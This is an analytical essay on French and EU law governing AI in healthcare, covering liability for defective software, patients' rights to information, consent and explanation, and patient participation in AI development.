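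Many clinicians use AI outside any such framework, and a hospital cannot train staff to oversee tools it does not know they use. Teston (2026), in *IA en santé*, cites a survey in which 91% of health professionals said they used AI in their practice, but only 24% of those users had a secure tool supervised by their organisation. Renner and colleagues report that Nancy's university hospital counted 440,000 staff connections to personal generative AI services in August 2025.

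The new advisory committee on AI in health, which first met on 18 November 2026, is meant to bring such practices to the government's attention. According to Teston, it will identify priority uses and risky practices and organise "algorithmo-vigilance", the monitoring of AI systems after deployment. Hospital federations, professional bodies and the patients' organisation France Assos Santé have seats, but manufacturers do not, to avoid conflicts of interest. The committee cannot impose duties on hospitals.

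### Does a breach of the Act make a product defective?

Morlet-Haïdara links these duties to compensation through the reform of EU product liability law, which was still a draft when she spoke. She correctly writes that the reform allows courts to presume a defect, but she overstates the reform's effect when she adds in brackets that any breach of the AI Act "constituera un défaut" (will constitute a defect).

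Product liability is strict, so the victim must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The reform became Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which expressly covers software. Under Article 10, a court presumes a defect if the victim shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm suffered. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption. In the hip example, proof that the training data contained too few elderly patients could trigger it. It should not be triggered by a paperwork gap unrelated to the missed fracture, or by the hospital's failure to train its staff, which breaches the Act but is not a flaw in the product.

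The directive also helps victims obtain evidence. Sénéchal (2023), in *Quelles responsabilités pour le recours à l'IA dans l'exploitation du robot ?*, explains that the proposal required manufacturers to disclose relevant evidence because they know far more about a complex product than the victim does. Morlet-Haïdara makes the same point, and the final directive kept this rule. Sénéchal also notes that the proposal treated anyone who makes a product for their own use as a manufacturer. The final text kept that wording, so a hospital that builds its own fracture tool could be strictly liable for it.

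Member states must transpose the directive by 9 December 2026, which in France means revising Articles 1245 and following of the Civil Code. The directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so anyone injured by an older product must still prove the defect under the existing rules. If France transposes the directive late, patients cannot rely on it directly against a private manufacturer, but judges must interpret French law in line with it as far as possible.

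The postponement of the AI Act leaves another gap for victims, who cannot base the presumption on a breach of the high-risk requirements until those requirements bind device manufacturers. Once the new liability rules apply, however, victims can base it on a breach of the MDR's safety requirements.

### What remains for the clinician

Morlet-Haïdara also cited a proposed directive on AI liability, which would have kept liability based on fault but made it easier to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. National law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

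She had approved of the proposal's reliance on fault because it fitted the "loi Kouchner", the French patients' rights law of 2002, which generally holds health professionals liable only for fault. Beroujon (2026), in *Usage de l'intelligence artificielle par le médecin*, does not think doctors' use of AI revolutionises the law, and calls fault the pillar of medical liability. But Beroujon, an administrative judge, also argues that the doctor answers to the patient for a defect in the AI. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, holds public hospitals liable even without fault for defective health products they use. But the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, ruled in 2012 that private practitioners who use such products are liable only for fault, unless they produced them.

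The woman with the missed hip fracture could therefore claim compensation from the public hospital for defective software without proving that the radiologist was careless. Against a radiologist in private practice, she would have to show that a competent colleague would have seen the fracture or ordered another test. The software's result would not excuse a radiologist who ignored a visible fracture. If the fracture was barely visible and the software had performed well until then, it would be much harder for her to prove fault.

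HAS and the CNIL tell clinicians that they remain fully responsible when they use AI. This is sound advice for daily practice, but a wrong result is not always the doctor's fault. The draft suggests considering compensation for harm without fault through ONIAM, the public fund for medical accidents, if France ever allows screening in which a professional does not review every result.

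## What patients are told, and what they can refuse or have explained

The duties described so far are those of the manufacturer to the hospital and of the hospital to its staff. None requires anyone to inform the patient, which is Morlet-Haïdara's main criticism of the AI Act. She writes that European law provides for informing the user, meaning the doctor or the institution, "en oubliant l'information du patient" (while forgetting to inform the patient). She adds that French law does provide for this.

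Morlet-Haïdara discusses information, consent and explainability separately, because a patient can have one without the others. For example, a woman may know that software analyzed her wrist X-ray, even though nobody asked her permission and nobody can explain why the software marked a fracture.

### Information before and after care

French doctors have a general duty to inform patients about their care under Article L. 1111-2 of the Public Health Code. Article L. 4001-3 adds specific rules for AI. It applies when a professional decides to use, for prevention, diagnosis or care, a medical device whose algorithm learned from "données massives" (big data). Its main rules are:

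- The professional must make sure that the patient knows about the use of the device and, where applicable, learns what interpretation resulted from it.
- The other professionals concerned must know about it too, and must have access to the results and to the patient data behind them.
- The designers must make sure that users can get an explanation of how the algorithm works.

Hub France IA, an association that promotes responsible AI, says in its *Rapport d'analyse détaillée* (2026) that patients should mainly learn that an algorithm is involved, which of their data it uses and what it found. On its reading, the doctor does not have to describe the technology in detail.

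Morlet-Haïdara sees a consensus that doctors should give this information before care, but also some doubt, which she does not explain. The doubt may come partly from how the article was drafted. Berta (2021), in *Amendement n° 1042*, proposed that the patient be informed "au préalable" (beforehand). The National Assembly adopted the amendment, but the final article lacks those words. It still requires the professional to ensure that the patient "en a été informée" (has been informed). The past tense suggests an earlier conversation, but the requirement to inform the patient beforehand is no longer explicit.

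She also wants doctors to tell patients about the result afterwards, and calls this essential when the doctor and the software disagree. If the software marks a hip as normal and the radiologist sees a fracture, the patient should hear about both readings. She leaves open who should inform patients and what training they need, and says professionals do a poor job of informing patients in practice.

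French law protects patients less fully than Morlet-Haïdara's conclusion suggests, because Article L. 4001-3 covers only medical devices, and much of the AI that professionals use is not a medical device. Hub France IA surveyed French health professionals and AI suppliers between February and May 2025 and received 1,097 complete responses. Of the 779 users who said what they used AI for, 51% named administrative work and documents, and 25% named diagnosis. The association warns that the sample is not representative, but it is plausible that administrative use is more common than diagnostic use. Article L. 4001-3 does not require a doctor who drafts a discharge letter with a general chatbot to tell the patient, although an invented allergy in that letter could hurt the patient.

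The general duty in Article L. 1111-2 might cover some of these uses, and the GDPR requires hospitals to tell patients how they process their data. In its April 2026 leaflet *Intelligence artificielle en santé*, the Haute Autorité de santé, France's health authority, gives patients a simpler rule, that professionals must tell them when using AI in their care. In a poll of 2,003 French people reported in Le Quotidien du médecin's *Un Français sur trois a déjà sollicité une IA sur sa santé*, 80% considered it important to know when AI plays a part in their care.

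### Consent and the possibility of refusing

Morlet-Haïdara concludes that doctors do not currently need a patient's consent to use AI. Article L. 1111-4 of the Code requires consent to a medical act or treatment, and she regards AI as only a tool for providing care. By the same logic, a patient who agrees to an X-ray does not have to approve the make of the machine. She also cites the wording of Article L. 4001-3, under which the professional "décide d'utiliser" (decides to use) the device. Hub France IA also finds no legal requirement for AI-specific consent, and advises hospitals to mention AI in the usual conversation before a patient consents to care.

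Yet she also writes that patients must be informed beforehand so that they can object to the use of AI. The two positions are compatible if the hospital uses AI by default and stops when a patient objects. But she cites no text that creates a right to object, and Article L. 4001-3 does not create one. Patients can refuse an X-ray altogether, but it is much less clear that they can insist on having one without the software.

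The GDPR gives the patient a limited argument for objecting. If a public hospital processes her data as part of its public-interest mission, Article 21 lets her object on grounds relating to her particular situation, but the hospital can override the objection if it has compelling reasons. A general dislike of AI would probably not be enough. Morlet-Haïdara's point about objecting is therefore better understood as a view about the purpose of informing patients than as a description of settled law.

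Patients' representatives are already asking questions that hospitals need to answer. France Assos Santé's *Plaidoyer IA dans les soins* (2024) quotes some from Ajaccio, in Corsica, about what the hospital tells patients when it uses AI, whether it needs their consent, and what happens if they refuse. The HAS and CNIL draft guide for hospitals has a separate sheet on information and consent, according to the CNIL's consultation questionnaire (2026).

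Morlet-Haïdara thinks patients may one day have to consent to care that autonomous AI carries out, and asks when. Her own reasoning suggests they would have to once no doctor performs the act, because the argument that AI needs no consent depends on its being a tool in a doctor's hands. The clearest case would be a robot that performs surgery on its own. In the poll of 2,003 people, 30% said they would accept an operation performed entirely by AI, so a hospital could hardly presume that patients agree.

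However, consent might not make such care lawful. On the strict reading of the GDPR that HAS and the CNIL take, software could not diagnose a patient on its own, even if the patient had signed a consent form.

### Explainability

According to Hub France IA, the CNIL defines explainability as the capacity to connect the elements an AI system took into account and make them understandable. Explainability in this sense requires much more than letting someone know that software was involved.

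Morlet-Haïdara points out that France already has a right of this kind for algorithms used by public authorities, such as Parcoursup, the university admissions platform. She doesn't think publishing source code, one way of making a public algorithm transparent, would be enough in medicine, where people need to understand the machine's decision. A patient would learn almost nothing from reading the code of an image-recognition program, because what the program learned is stored in millions of numerical values that nobody wrote by hand.

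Article L. 4001-3 also disappoints Morlet-Haïdara on explainability. It requires designers to give an explanation to "les utilisateurs" (the users), which she thinks means doctors rather than patients. The AI Act's transparency duty seems unclear to her, and also aimed mainly at the user. She therefore concludes that patients have no guaranteed right to explainability.

Another weakness is that the article requires designers to explain how the algorithm works, which is different from explaining a particular result. A manufacturer could describe the training data and the error rate without being able to show why the software marked this patient's wrist. The lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu reads the duty more broadly in Le Quotidien du Médecin, saying that the manufacturer must be able to explain the decision process the machine followed.

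Morlet-Haïdara calls it "délicat" (tricky) to fill the gap by making doctors explain the software to patients. She also mentions the black-box problem, that even specialists cannot always explain a result. The radiologist depends on what the manufacturer discloses. A duty to explain results that no one can explain would encourage doctors to say nothing or make something up. But the radiologist can still say what the software flagged, how often it is wrong, whether they agree and what they saw on the X-ray. For most patients, that is probably more useful than an account of the algorithm.

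*La boîte noire et le médecin*, a study of the legal issue of explainability in medical AI focused on oncology and neurology, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about Europe, that the AI Act is likely to give substance to the principles of explainability and transparency. Whether it does so for patients depends on which articles apply to the system.

### What the Act gives patients

Article 13 supports Morlet-Haïdara's criticism. It requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, partly through the instructions. The information goes to the hospital rather than the patient, both for a device that reads scans and for software that sorts emergency patients.

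Article 26(11) contradicts Morlet-Haïdara. A deployer that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. This duty covers only Annex III systems. A hospital will therefore have to tell emergency patients that software is helping to triage them, but the Act will not require it to tell patients that software is reading their scans, because image-reading devices are high-risk only through Annex I.

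Article 86 comes closest to the right that she finds missing from the Act. It lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A man who waited four hours with a heart attack because triage software gave him low priority would have a good case. The hospital might explain that the software relied on his pulse and his description of the pain, and that a nurse confirmed the ranking.

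The right in Article 86 also partly avoids the two difficulties she raises. The request goes to the hospital, so the burden doesn't fall on an individual nurse or doctor. The hospital has to explain the decision and the part AI played in it, which it can often do without explaining how the system works internally. But Article 86 doesn't help a patient whose tumour an image-reading device missed.

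The chatbot rule in Article 50 protects patients who interact directly with an AI system. If a chatbot questions patients at home after surgery, its provider must make sure they know it is AI, unless that is obvious. The rule does not require telling patients about a program that sends its results only to a radiologist, because that program does not interact with them. Hub France IA therefore goes too far when it infers that transparency has become a general principle for all AI systems.

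| System | Must someone tell the patient under the AI Act? | Right to an explanation under Article 86? | Must the doctor tell the patient under Article L. 4001-3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage software | Yes, Article 26(11) | Yes, if the decision affects the patient seriously enough | Only if it is a medical device trained on big data |
| Image-reading device | No | No | Yes, if trained on big data |
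| Chatbot that questions patients | Yes, Article 50, unless obvious | Normally no | Only if it is such a device and a professional chose to use it |
| General chatbot that drafts a doctor's letters | No | No | No |

Her criticism therefore holds for most diagnostic devices but not for the Act as a whole. She may have overstated it because she was working partly from the original 2021 proposal, since her slides still use its word "user". That proposal had a transparency rule for chatbots, but negotiators later added the duty in Article 26(11) and the right in Article 86.

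The harm at stake doesn't easily justify treating triage and image-reading differently, since a missed cancer can be as serious as a wrong place in the queue. Article 18 of the MDR, which is also EU product law, requires manufacturers of implants to supply information for the patient, including a card that identifies the device. The EU could have required something similar for diagnostic AI, even if the Act regulates products and national law already governs what doctors tell patients.

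For now, patients depend on French law even more than the table suggests. The duty in Article 26(11) starts only in December 2027. Article 86 is not in the chapter that the 2026 amendment postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the classification rules for Annex III also start then. Article 50's rule on chatbots has applied since August 2026.

### Protection without participation

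In the podcast, Morlet-Haïdara discusses the part patients play in developing AI as well as their individual rights. According to MedShake Studio's summary, the law paradoxically protects patients without encouraging them to take part, and leaving them out could lead to distrust and to tools that don't meet real needs and that people then abandon.

The claim about the law is broadly correct. Article 35 of the GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned when they assess the impact of data processing, but only "where appropriate". The AI Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct that promote stakeholders' participation in design, so a manufacturer can comply with both laws without consulting patients.

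The episode's summary also says that 45% of professionals do not tell their patients they use AI. MedShake Studio names neither the survey nor the sample, so the number is weak evidence. It does not appear in the published results of one possible source, a survey run through PulseLife, a digital platform for health professionals whose founder, Grégoire Pigné, belongs to the Cercle P. *Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, by Alati, Pigné and colleagues, reports what 1,625 respondents, a quarter of them students, answered about use, confidence, benefits, concerns and training, but nothing about whether professionals tell patients.

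The missing details could change what the 45% figure means. It points to widespread disregard of patients' right to know if it refers only to professionals who use AI, but a figure for all professionals could include many who don't use AI and so had nothing to disclose. Of the 1,455 people who answered Alati and colleagues' question about use, 46.3% did not use AI in their work. Even among users, the figure would show a breach of Article L. 4001-3 only where the AI was a medical device.

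### The Cercle P and its proposals

Morlet-Haïdara comments on the Cercle P report as a member of the group. The drug company Pfizer France founded it in 2016, and she is one of its five members, according to the Cercle P's *IA en santé : la participation des patients* (2025), a statement published before the Paris AI summit. The other members include Anca Petre, who hosts the podcast and founded MedShake Studio; Pigné, a patient who founded a platform for chronic illness; and the head of the company Tribun Health. In the credits to the report's companion episode, MedShake Studio's *Le rôle central du patient dans le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle*, the producer acknowledges Pfizer France's support.

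Pfizer has an interest in the subject, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong. The statement praises AI's potential to speed up the discovery of treatments and calls for easier collection and sharing of health data. Its evidence of patients' views is thin. The group questioned 35 patient representatives at Pfizer's own patient forum in November 2024. Of these, 27 (77%) wanted professionals to inform patients systematically about AI, and 28 (80%) wanted patients involved in developing and steering it. The much larger poll supports the demand for information but not the demand for a role in development.

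The group's most concrete proposal is for volunteer patients to beta test AI tools during development and report problems. The podcast also suggests building communities of these volunteers with the help of Mon Espace Santé, the national online health record. MedShake Studio doesn't explain how this would work, but the service could invite suitable patients to take part, such as people with diabetes when a company is developing a tool for them.

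Such testing could reveal that patients misunderstand a warning or that those with arthritic hands can't use an app. It would be less likely to reveal bias, because people who manage their health online and volunteer for trials are unlikely to represent those who do neither. If the testing affected real care, stricter rules would apply. Morlet-Haïdara finds no reference to consent to AI in the European texts, but Article 61 of the AI Act requires informed consent from participants in real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox.

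The podcast also covers why AI should not be assessed as if it were simply a medicine. This is slightly at odds with Morlet-Haïdara's comparison of the Act's duties to those for medicines, but the two can be reconciled. Both products need supervision from design to use, although software, unlike a pill, can change after release.

The law presumes that patients consent to the collection of their health data unless they object, but Morlet-Haïdara points out in her slides that they can object only if someone has informed them. Companies then trade in anonymised databases built from data that patients gave for free. She still opposes letting people sell their own data, because one person's record is worth very little and the seller could face discrimination from insurers, banks or employers. She mentions a tax on commercial data deals instead. The podcast's idea of health data as a "bien commun"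 (common good) fits this view.

### How the patients' federation sees it

France Assos Santé (2026) speaks for nearly 100 national associations and trains the 15,000 representatives who sit on hospital and public health bodies, so it has a much stronger claim than the Cercle P to represent patients. Both want information and a human-centred approach. In its *Manifeste IA dans les soins* (2025), France Assos Santé notes that every speech at the Paris summit mentioned patients, and asks whether the plans announced there meet patients' expectations.

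The Cercle P presents participation as a condition for AI's success and wants to teach patients about the technology's added value. France Assos Santé pays more attention to what goes wrong. Its 2024 advocacy document describes complaints from patients who went from one consultation to another in severe pain after a vertebral fracture was missed. The representatives suspected that AI has more trouble with such fractures, and wanted radiologists to double their checks. They also asked whether the radiologist or the AI signs the imaging report.
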